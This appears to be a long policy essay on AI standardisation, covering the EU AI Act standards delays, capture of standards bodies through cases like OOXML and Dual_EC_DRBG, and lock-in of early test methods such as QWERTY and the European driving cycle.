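The committee missed the April deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later, which the committee also missed.

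People involved gave several reasons. The committee's secretariat told EU governments that many of the experts were new to drafting standards, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality, wrote that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also noted that the revision of a European cement standard had gone on for over a decade, and suggested that AI might be a little harder to standardize.

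In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could then comment before each draft went to public enquiry, when national bodies consult the public and vote.

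Normally the committee deals with the enquiry comments and then puts the final text to a formal vote. Under the new measures, it could skip that vote if the enquiry result was positive, and leave the comments for the next version. For example, if a patients' group pointed out during the enquiry that a required test did not include callers with strong accents, the committee could publish the standard with that flaw and correct it in the next version. CEN and CENELEC promised that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication.

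These measures caused heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary, but the Commission has since proposed changes to speed up European standardisation in general, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

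The Commission also said it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry, so as to catch legal problems earlier, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This assessment could also take time. The committee finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but the enquiry version is dated May 2026.

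prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard took roughly two years, compared with 38 months for ISO/IEC 42001, but missed the original deadline by 15 months.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework that developers in any sector can use to govern, document and control an AI system throughout its life cycle. EN 18286 is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, so an auditor could not use it to judge whether the emergency-call company's tests were any good.

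### The position in December 2026

EN 18286, which the Commission cited in the EU's Official Journal in October, is the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The presumption covers only the quality management requirements, so a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its system meets the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and security.

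The other requested standards were still in development in October, 18 months after the first deadline, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The German enquiry on the risk management draft ran until 11 November 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

Several other European AI standards exist, but they have no such legal effect. ETUC reports that Europe adopted ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 followed in 2026. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has also published EN 18274, on the skills of professional AI ethicists. The Commission had not requested this standard.

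All this work concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment and emergency services. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and instead referred their developers to a code of practice. Europe has therefore not tried to replace an international test for dangerous capabilities.

The delays also led the Commission to propose, in November 2025, postponing the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The final regulation on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

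The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the emergency-call software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for the new dates, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

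### The dispute over common specifications

Some critics think Europe should not have departed from international standards at all. In early 2023, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards*, which accuses the EU of ignoring years of work at ISO and IEC to give European companies an advantage. It argues that China and Japan tried the same thing and made it harder for their own companies to grow abroad.

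ITIF objected most strongly to common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when there is no suitable European standard. It argued that Commission officials could write them in private, without the safeguards of an international standards body. ITIF also warned that the Commission could create the need for them by setting impossible deadlines.

The Commission set a ten-week deadline in 2025, and the standards bodies missed it. But in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. The final Act lets developers use another solution instead of common specifications if they can justify it as at least equivalent, although ITIF described the specifications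 as mandatory.

The European Commission replies to the broader charge that it prefers international standards where they fit the law. Its 2025 request allows European standards to draw fully or partly on ISO and IEC texts if these are compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives and with EU values. In practice, Europe has been selective. ISO and IEC lead the work on one standard for recording what AI systems do and another for testing the robustness of neural networks.

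ITIF argues that values belong in regulations and are not built into standards. The emergency-call example suggests otherwise, since a standard that defines risk by the company's objectives can lead to a different decision from one that defines it by harm to callers. The complaint about cost is stronger, because a Canadian company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to do more work to sell a high-risk system in Europe, even if it can reuse some of its procedures.

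ITIF also accuses the EU of breaking its trade commitments. However, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement allows governments to reject a standard that is inappropriate for their objective, and the Commission's finding about risk is an argument for rejecting one on those grounds.

### How much this counts against lock-in

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, began its own quality management standard within nine months of ISO/IEC 42001's publication rather than rely on the international one. By then, companies had had little time to build their procedures around ISO/IEC 42001, and no law depended on it.

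The EU also had advantages that most governments lack. It has its own standards bodies, officials who can assess drafts, and a market large enough that foreign companies will put up with a second standard. Costa Rica or Kenya would have found this much harder. The EU could also act alone, whereas changing ISO/IEC 42001 would take a vote of the member countries.

A management standard is probably also easier to replace than a test. The emergency-call company can rewrite its procedures to meet a new management standard and keep most of its records. But if Europe replaced an international test of how well software ranks emergency calls, earlier results would no longer be comparable with new ones, and testing laboratories would need new equipment or data.

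On the other hand, the high-risk rules start 16 months late. In the example, at one death a year, one or two more people would die before the Act required the company to deal with its fault. But the decision not to accept ISO/IEC 42001 does not explain the whole delay. Accepting it would have filled one of the ten areas, and the committee would still have had to write standards where nothing suitable existed. The EU could also have kept the original date and let companies show compliance in other ways, though this would have cost them more.

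The rush may have damaged trust in the process as well. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge find that the Commission has intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, including by taking part in working group discussions. They argue that such tactics could put the legitimacy of European standardization at risk. Their evidence includes ten interviews, but most interviewees would talk freely only off the record, so some of the claims are hard to check.

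EN 18286 now has a legal advantage in Europe that ISO/IEC 42001 never had. This could make EN 18286 harder to replace, because a better version would have to go through drafting, an enquiry and a Commission assessment before it gave companies the same protection. The Commission's request also defines the "state of the art" as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. The committee would therefore not have to consider a new method for testing AI systems until it was widely accepted.

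## Who controls standards committees

A standards committee needs people who understand the product, and most of those people work for the companies that sell it. Those companies may use their position to keep the rules weak. Researchers use the term "capture" for cases where a rule-making body comes to serve those it should constrain.

### How companies influence a committee

The simplest way to gain influence over a standards committee is to pay for people's time. In *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, an officer on one national AI committee says such committees may have more than a hundred members on paper. By the officer's account, about twenty follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that pays one person to write full-time can therefore have more influence than dozens of members who only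 attend meetings.

A company can also place staff in several national delegations. National standards bodies admit any company with a local office, so a multinational can join in ten countries while a small German company joins only in Germany. In countries where the multinational has no office, it can hire consultants, who don't have to say publicly who their clients are. One expert saw people from seven countries support the same view in a meeting, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager".

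The editor of a standard prepares the drafts and works comments into them, so other members who object are responding to the editor's text. A company can also shape that text without holding the editor's job, because drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and the company can submit its written internal policy. If the final standard is close to that policy, the company has little to change to comply.

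Companies can also choose which standards body to work through, and this affects who else has a seat. Consumer groups and trade unions have a guaranteed place in CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, but no automatic seat at ISO and IEC. Governments also choose between bodies. The European Commission reportedly left a third European body, ETSI, out of its request for AI standards because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it.

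A company can use a fast-track procedure at the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, where an approved outside organisation can submit a finished standard straight to the enquiry vote. National bodies then have a few months to judge a text that its sponsors may have spent years writing.

### Baby formula at the Codex Alimentarius

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN food standards body that narrowly approved the disputed limits on growth hormones, publishes the names of everyone who attends its meetings, so researchers can measure industry's presence. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, counted the attendees at its nutrition committee's meetings from 2015 to 2019, while the committee was revising a standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children over six months old.

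Food companies and their associations supplied 28.5% of national delegates, health ministries 21.9%, and civil society groups 1.1%. An average meeting had 63 industry delegates and two or three from civil society. In at least four delegations, the only delegate was from the food industry. Industry also supplied 70.8% of the observers, who can speak but not vote.

The pattern held over the longer period from 2009 to 2019. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, Castro and colleagues, 2022) found private-sector delegates in 30 of the 37 delegations that attended most regularly. On average, they made up 68% of the German delegation.

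These figures measure access, and countries' positions don't always match them. One dispute was over companies giving follow-up formula almost the same name and packaging as infant formula, which lets them promote infant formula where advertising it is illegal. The EU had no industry delegates, but it opposed citing a World Health Assembly resolution that called for an end to inappropriate promotion. Switzerland's delegation was at least three-quarters industry in the last three years of the study, yet it at first supported a ban on this cross-promotion.

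Companies can also lobby a government at home, which a count of delegates would not show. Public health experts interviewed for *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* described such lobbying as one of industry's main ways of influencing Codex.

The committee eventually dropped the word "cross-promotion" but agreed that formula for older infants could not carry images, text or numbers that have the same effect. Industry got part of what it wanted, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to its delegates, because the US and other governments also argued that the term was undefined and could restrict trade.

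### Microsoft's document format

In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry association, approved Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format used by Microsoft's Word and Excel. It then submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, to ISO and IEC through their fast-track process. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an international standard, and Microsoft's competitors IBM and Sun supported it. Some governments were considering buying only software that used a standard format, so Microsoft had a lot to gain from approval.

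National bodies had five months to vote on OOXML. During 2007 the joint committee grew from 30 to 41 participating members, and most newcomers voted for it. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with the vote, an offer the company called a mistake. The Swedish standards body cancelled the result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

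The draft failed in September 2007. Of the participating members that voted, 53% supported it, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against it, just over the limit of a quarter. National bodies had submitted more than 3,500 comments. In February 2008, a five-day meeting in Geneva to address the comments settled most of the proposed changes in a single vote, without discussing them one by one. Countries could then change their votes, and the standard passed with 75% of the participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

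The two-thirds rule did some good, because the first defeat forced Ecma to propose hundreds of corrections. IBM also lobbied hard on the other side, so this was partly a fight between large companies. But the procedure gave new members the same vote as countries that had worked on document formats for years.

The sudden growth in membership also damaged later work. Ballots in the subcommittee on document formats counted only if at least half of its participating members voted, and many of the newcomers stopped voting once OOXML was settled. Martin Bryan, who led one of the subcommittee's working groups, complained that ballots on other standards were failing as a result, and called the trend "standardization by corporation".

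The AI committee could face the same problem if a test decided which models companies could sell. A country can become a participating member shortly before a vote, even if it has no one who can judge the test.

### A random-number generator with a hidden weakness

Government agencies can capture a committee too. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the unguessable numbers that encryption software needs. ISO and IEC included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST, the American standards institute, did so in 2006.

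The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step the generator takes a secret number r. It multiplies Q by r to produce its output, and multiplies P by r to produce its next secret state. Someone who sees the output cannot normally work out r. But suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the output by d and get

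d × rQ = r × dQ = rP,

which gives the next secret state, and with it every later output. The generator removes 16 bits from each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

The standard did not explain how P and Q were chosen, so users could not tell whether somebody knew d. Some committee members noticed this. John Kelsey of NIST asked about the origin of Q in 2004, and two members from the company Certicom described the possible back door in a 2005 patent application. The committees still approved the method with the unexplained points.

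In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed publicly how the back door could work. NIST kept the method in its standard and didn't advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after the *New York Times* reported on leaked documents in which the NSA described becoming the standard's sole editor. NIST published the final version that removed the method in June 2015, nearly eight years after the public warning and nine years after it first published the standard.

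The US government has never confirmed that the NSA knew d. But outside experts who reviewed the case for NIST in 2014 concluded that the institute had relied too much on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own. Involving the best experts did not help when they worked for an organisation that might benefit from the flaw.

An AI test that relies on secret questions could have a similar weakness. If one developer supplied the questions for a common chemical weapons test, other countries could not tell whether that developer's own model had been trained on them. The committee would need an independent body to write the questions, or at least to check where they came from.

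### Who gets their way

These are extreme cases, and a study of famous scandals would exaggerate how often capture happens. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli looked at ordinary standard-setting in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), which draws on surveys of companies in several countries and industries. They found that technical quality and market size did not explain who got their way at ISO and IEC. Companies did better if they learned about new proposals early through their national system and could use it to present a single, coordinated position.

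European companies had an advantage over American ones in ISO and IEC because Germany and the UK each have one main national standards body, which fits the way ISO and IEC work. The US has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often learned about a proposal late, when changing it was hard. In financial reporting, American companies had the advantage because the US had one dominant standard-setter and Europe was divided.

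The surveys relied on companies' own accounts of their influence, and companies may misjudge it. The findings also apply less to the largest AI companies. Unlike start-ups and university laboratories, these companies can join several national delegations, so they do not depend on the American system.

Industry also loses, even with very good access to regulators. Kevin Young, in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), studied how banks lobbied the Basel Committee, which sets international rules on bank capital, while it wrote its second accord. Banking groups met the regulators often and sent them a lot of material, but they had mixed success, and the regulators rejected many of their demands.

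Ranjit Lall was more pessimistic in *From failure to failure* (2012). He argued that large international banks got much of what they wanted because their contacts told them about the agenda before smaller banks and other groups heard of it. Both accounts can be partly right, since banks could lose most arguments and still gain from shaping the first proposal. Young's findings are only moderate reassurance about AI standards, because the Basel Committee consists of public officials with their own staff and legal powers, unlike an ISO working group.

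### When lobbying loosens an agreement and when it tightens one

Giovanni Maggi and Ralph Ossa's *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023) models governments that negotiate rules while producers lobby them. In the model, whether lobbying weakens an international agreement depends on whether producers in different countries want the same thing.

Developers in different countries usually agree about rules that apply to products. If country A requires a test for every model sold there, developers in both A and B have to pay for it, and both would like A to drop it. They disagree about rules on production. If A requires tight security in every laboratory on its territory, A's developer has higher costs, and B's developer may win some customers from it.

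In this example, which uses invented numbers, lobbying makes each government count a point of lost profit as two, and the public benefit is 5 points in both cases.

| Illustrative rule in country A | Effect on A's developer | Effect on B's developer | If A decides alone | If A and B negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model sold in A | Loses 2 | Loses 2 | Strict, because 5 is more than 4 | Lax, because 5 is less than 8 |
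| Secure every laboratory in A | Loses 3 | Gains 2 | Lax, because 5 is less than 6 | Strict, because 5 is more than 2 |

When A decides alone on the test, its government hears only from its own developer. In the negotiations, B's government also represents B's developer, and the two lobbies together defeat the test. That is a bad result because the public would gain 5 points from the test, while the developers would actually lose only 4. For the security rule, negotiation improves the result because the gain to B's developer offsets much of the loss to A's.

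Maggi and Ossa conclude that if lobbies are strong enough, agreements on product standards deregulate too much and leave people worse off, while agreements on production rules tighten regulation and leave them better off. They use "production rules" to mean rules that apply where a company makes its product, such as limits on factory pollution. Management standards like ISO/IEC 42001 do not always fit that description.

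The model helps explain why early agreement might raise standards in one area of AI and lower them in another. The race between countries that Cihon feared is close to the production case, since a government regulates the companies it hosts lightly to keep their investment. An international agreement could help there, for example on laboratory security or how companies supervise AI systems they use internally. A common test for AI models on sale is closer to the product case, where lobbies have the most to gain from working together.

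The outcome in the product case is less bad when harm crosses borders. If A's test also protected people in B from a downloadable model, B's government would have a reason to defend the test. In the example, the two governments would keep the test if that protection were worth more than 3 points to B.

Developers may also disagree about product rules. A large company might welcome an expensive test that its smaller rivals could not afford. The public could then get a strict test and less competition, a result the example leaves out.

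### Who sits on the European AI committee

JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, does not publish a list of its members. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others who were described as members in posts or on conference pages.

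It found 143 people on the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative, while Microsoft and IBM each had four.

Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm that everyone it counted was a member, and the European Commission put the total at more than 200. If the total was 200 and everyone on the list was a member, industry and consultancies had between 39% and 68% of the places, depending on who the other 57 members were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in its list, but consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn.

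The European Commission has given two different accounts of who participates. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The questionnaire results are on a platform that outsiders cannot use. The two counts may classify consultants differently, since consultants might describe themselves as independent.

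Who drafts the standards probably matters more than either figure. Corporate Europe Observatory found listed editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards that the European committee was considering, and six of those editors worked for companies. A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001 and the corresponding European work.

Even so, the companies failed to make ISO/IEC 42001 the EU's quality management standard, despite what one expert described as "a big push from the US, from Big Tech". Europe wrote its own standard, after a dispute that delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The same expert said that nobody on the international committee had challenged its definition of risk until the European committee considered it as part of a law. Outside scrutiny can therefore correct a committee's text, but in this case it came after the international standard was finished and required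 a regulator with the power to reject that standard.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes public. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in a letter of 26 September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and expects the Commission to monitor their development in detail.

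The Commission replied that it had seven officials registered as observers on the committee and would review every finished standard itself. It did not hold a list of the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that the public has no right to see drafts and minutes until the Official Journal cites a standard, because the standard is not part of EU law before then. That argument is weak in practice, because the important choices are made before the citation.

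The most serious disagreement was about conflicts of interest. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have none. The Commission objected that the same rule would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to ban providers, but a rule could let a Microsoft employee take part while requiring the committee to publish that fact. The Commission's only comment on publishing members' names and affiliations was that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

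The Commission also pays other groups to take part. On average, it gives the consumer association ANEC €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for their work on all the standards they follow, including those on AI. These groups cannot vote on the final text, but some have important roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group writing the standards on risk and quality management.

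### Why companies have to be involved

The people who know most about testing advanced AI work for the companies that build it. A committee without them might require a test that is impossible to run, or miss a way for a model to hide what it can do. Companies will also have to apply the standard, and they can say which requirements would cost a lot and achieve little.

Companies also have different interests. The European committee includes DEKRA, which tests and certifies products and may gain from stricter requirements. A hospital supplier such as Philips buys AI models and sells products that contain them, so it has reason to want reliable evidence from developers.

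The committees may have too few people from the leading frontier AI laboratories, even though they have many from the technology industry as a whole. Corporate Europe Observatory names Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei among the large technology firms on JTC 21, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal committees. A committee could therefore be under strong commercial influence while its members know little about the most dangerous models.

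Paying for public experts would help with both problems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy specialists want money from outside the industry to fund the specifications that define what counts as safe or tested, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would reduce companies' financial influence over the rules, although independent testers would still need access to the companies' models. Companies now grant this access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

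### The companies' own standards body

The largest developers are planning their own standards body, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

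*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the certification of independent auditors. It is unclear how the authority would enforce them. The companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

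FINRA has two protections against capture: the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it, and its board must have more public members than industry members. The AI body could adopt the same board rule even if no government agency supervised it, and the companies have considered some independent people for senior posts. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation organisation METR, but the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

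The authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and need assessment. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of downloadable models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who would have little say in its rules.

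In early December 2026 the companies' authority was still a plan, with no reported launch, but demand for its work was growing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would create a government regulator in the Commerce Department, and two of them rely on independent organisations to check the models. If the companies' authority publishes criteria for auditors first, those criteria could become the norm before Congress passes any of the bills.

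### Whether acting early makes capture worse

As supporters of waiting warn, a hurried committee is likely to start from the developers' own texts, and outsiders have little time to object. One non-profit expert on the European committee needed nine months to get access to documents. A committee that finished in a year would have settled most of its draft before that expert could comment. Büthe and Mattli's surveys and Lall's account of the Basel Committee suggest that this early stage matters a great deal.

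Waiting to harmonize standards also has risks. By the time Microsoft sought approval for its document format, it had a huge business to protect and worked hard to win the vote. An AI developer whose best-selling model might fail a new test would have an even stronger reason to lobby. Early on, companies know less about which test will hurt them, so some may accept a strict one.

Waiting does not by itself give consumer groups and public experts more influence either. Codex adopted its standard for follow-up formula in 1987, twelve years after Switzerland submitted the first draft. New Zealand proposed a review in 2010, and the committee had still not finished it in November 2022. Even after all that time, civil society had a far smaller presence than industry.

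Early agreement therefore makes capture through drafting more likely, while companies are more likely to fight over the votes if agreement comes late. Capture through drafting is harder to notice because it leaves no disputed ballot or sudden rush of new members. It is also more worrying for a test with a pass mark, since a weak first draft could become the starting point for every later edition.

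A government that wants to act early can reduce this risk by paying independent experts before drafting begins and requiring everyone on the committee to disclose who pays them. It could also wait until outsiders have tried to break the test before giving it legal force. If NIST had done this with Dual_EC_DRBG, Shumow and Ferguson's warning might have come before the standard instead of a year after it.

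## When an early technical method became hard to replace

Capture may explain why Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in an American standard for nearly eight years after a public warning. But a poor method can also last for years without anyone protecting it, because so many people use it that nobody wants to switch alone. Economists call this lock-in, and it is the main danger of agreeing on an AI test too soon.

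### How an inferior method can win

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the choice between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, reproduces the payoffs from one version of the model. To apply them to AI, suppose method A is the exam on chemical weapons and method B is the laboratory trial with volunteers. Both improve as testers gain experience and collect results to compare. The trial starts out expensive and unreliable but improves faster.

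| Earlier adopters of the method | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A (exam)** | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| **Payoff from B (trial)** | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

Developers choose one after another. The first picks the exam because it gives 10 points and the trial gives only 4. Each use makes the exam slightly better for the next developer, so later developers pick it too, and the trial never gets enough users to improve. The first 100 developers receive 1,495 points in total, but would have received 1,885 if they had all used the trial. The next developer still gets 20 points from the exam and 4 from the trial, and would choose the trial only if at least 54 others had already used it.

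An early lead can also decide the outcome when neither method is better for everyone. In another version of the model, half the adopters prefer A by 2 points, half prefer B by 2 points, and each earlier adoption of a method adds a tenth of a point to its value. Once one method is more than 20 adopters ahead, even those who prefer the other one choose it. If adopters arrive in random order, each method has an even chance of winning, but a head start of ten adopters raises A's chance to about three in four. Thirty countries adopting a test together would give it a head start of thirty, enough that every later adopter would choose it too.

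*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) compares this to drivers on an island who happen to settle on one side of the road. A small reward for individual drivers who change sides would probably not work. But a government can move everyone at once, as Sweden did when it switched from the left to the right on 3 September 1967.

The strength of lock-in depends on how much people mind using different methods. In *Standardization in Decentralized Economies*, Auriol and Benaim find that people who strongly dislike incompatibility always end up with a common standard, but sometimes an inferior one. They find no lock-in when people tolerate incompatibility. A developer can run two tests on the same AI model, whereas a train cannot run on two track widths, so lock-in should be weaker for AI tests than for railways. Regulators who want to compare results between countries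 will mind differences between tests more than developers do.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in. Early typewriters jammed when their metal typebars collided, and the designers rearranged the keys to make this less common. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argues that the layout stayed in use after the problem was solved. By the 1890s, some machines did not jam this way, and some had a more sensible layout. But instructors had developed touch typing for QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most offices had. Changing a typewriter's keys was much cheaper than retraining a typist, so rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

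August Dvorak, a professor, patented an alternative keyboard layout in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. If that was right, typists had been using an inferior layout for decades.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. Their article *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) describes their search for a Navy report that compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 retrained on QWERTY. The two groups' progress was measured differently, and one of the differences cut the reported improvement on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study, and a later researcher said he had run the experiment himself.

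Part of David's argument still holds. Puffert says that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered the claim that typing schools gave QWERTY its lead. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) also concludes that the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem. But the disadvantage of keeping QWERTY looks small and does not clearly justify retraining everyone. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2% to 6% for Dvorak's layout, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%.

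Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that serious lock-in happens often, since people can foresee a bad outcome and have an incentive to prevent it. For example, the owner of method B could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price. That could work for a keyboard, but a public safety test usually has no owner who would profit from its success, so a government or charity would have to pay for the early trials.

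Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example than the keyboard. Puffert cites research suggesting that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, although another historian has defended the small ones. Collieries and other companies owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War.

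### What holds a test method in place

Replacing a test breaks the comparison with earlier results. The comparison is easier to restore in AI, because a developer that keeps its old models can run the new test on them, while a car regulator can't easily find a fleet of unused cars from 2001. Repeating an exam on ten old models might cost very little, but repeating a trial with volunteers would cost about as much each time as the original.

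New equipment and staff training cost a great deal for car crash tests and much less for an exam that runs on a computer. The cost of a laboratory trial falls in between because it needs rooms, supervisors and volunteers, so a trial that replaced an exam would be harder to replace than the exam was.

Certificates issued under the old test are a further difficulty. If a regulator withdraws them, it punishes companies that followed the rules, but if it leaves them in force, products that passed only the weaker test stay on sale. Most of these certificates would soon stop mattering because developers replace their online models so often, but a model that people have downloaded can remain in use indefinitely.

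Legal obstacles to replacing a test may last the longest, because laws, contracts and taxes can all refer to the test or to the numbers it produces. If thirty countries ban models that score above 40% on the exam, that threshold would not apply to the laboratory trial, and each country would have to set a new one. Switching would also take each country time and money, and it would gain less if the others did not follow, so they could spend years waiting for one another.

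### The European driving cycle

For more than two decades, European regulators measured car emissions by running cars through a fixed driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. The urban part of this test, the New European Driving Cycle, dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster part in the early 1990s. A European Union (1991) directive called for stricter emission standards "based on total harmonization". In the full cycle, a car covered 11 km in just under 20 minutes, averaging 33.6 km/h and reaching 120 km/h, according to TransportPolicy.net's *EU: Light-duty*.

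The cycle was meant for checking exhaust pollutants. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, reported in *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) that the cycle was not designed to measure average fuel use or carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>), and that manufacturers could exploit some of its features. In 2009 the EU nevertheless based CO<sub>2</sub> targets on the cycle, with penalties for manufacturers that missed them. Many member states also taxed cars according to their official emissions.

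*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official CO<sub>2</sub> figures with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more CO<sub>2</sub> on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 the gap was 39%. Official emissions fell by 30% over that period, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10%.

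New technology explains some of the gap's growth. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, for example, and by 2017 almost every new car had it. But most of the growth came from manufacturers optimising for the test and using its loopholes. They supplied the values that laboratories used to simulate air and road resistance, and independent testers measured higher resistance than the manufacturers had reported. The gap also tended to jump when a company redesigned a model. Tietge and colleagues point out that this penalised manufacturers with realistic figures, because their rivals could meet the targets more cheaply.

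The targets and penalties cannot be the only cause of the gap. An earlier ICCT analysis found it growing faster after 2007, two years before the EU adopted them. Even with a poor test, emissions on the road fell, though by only about a third as much as in the official figures.

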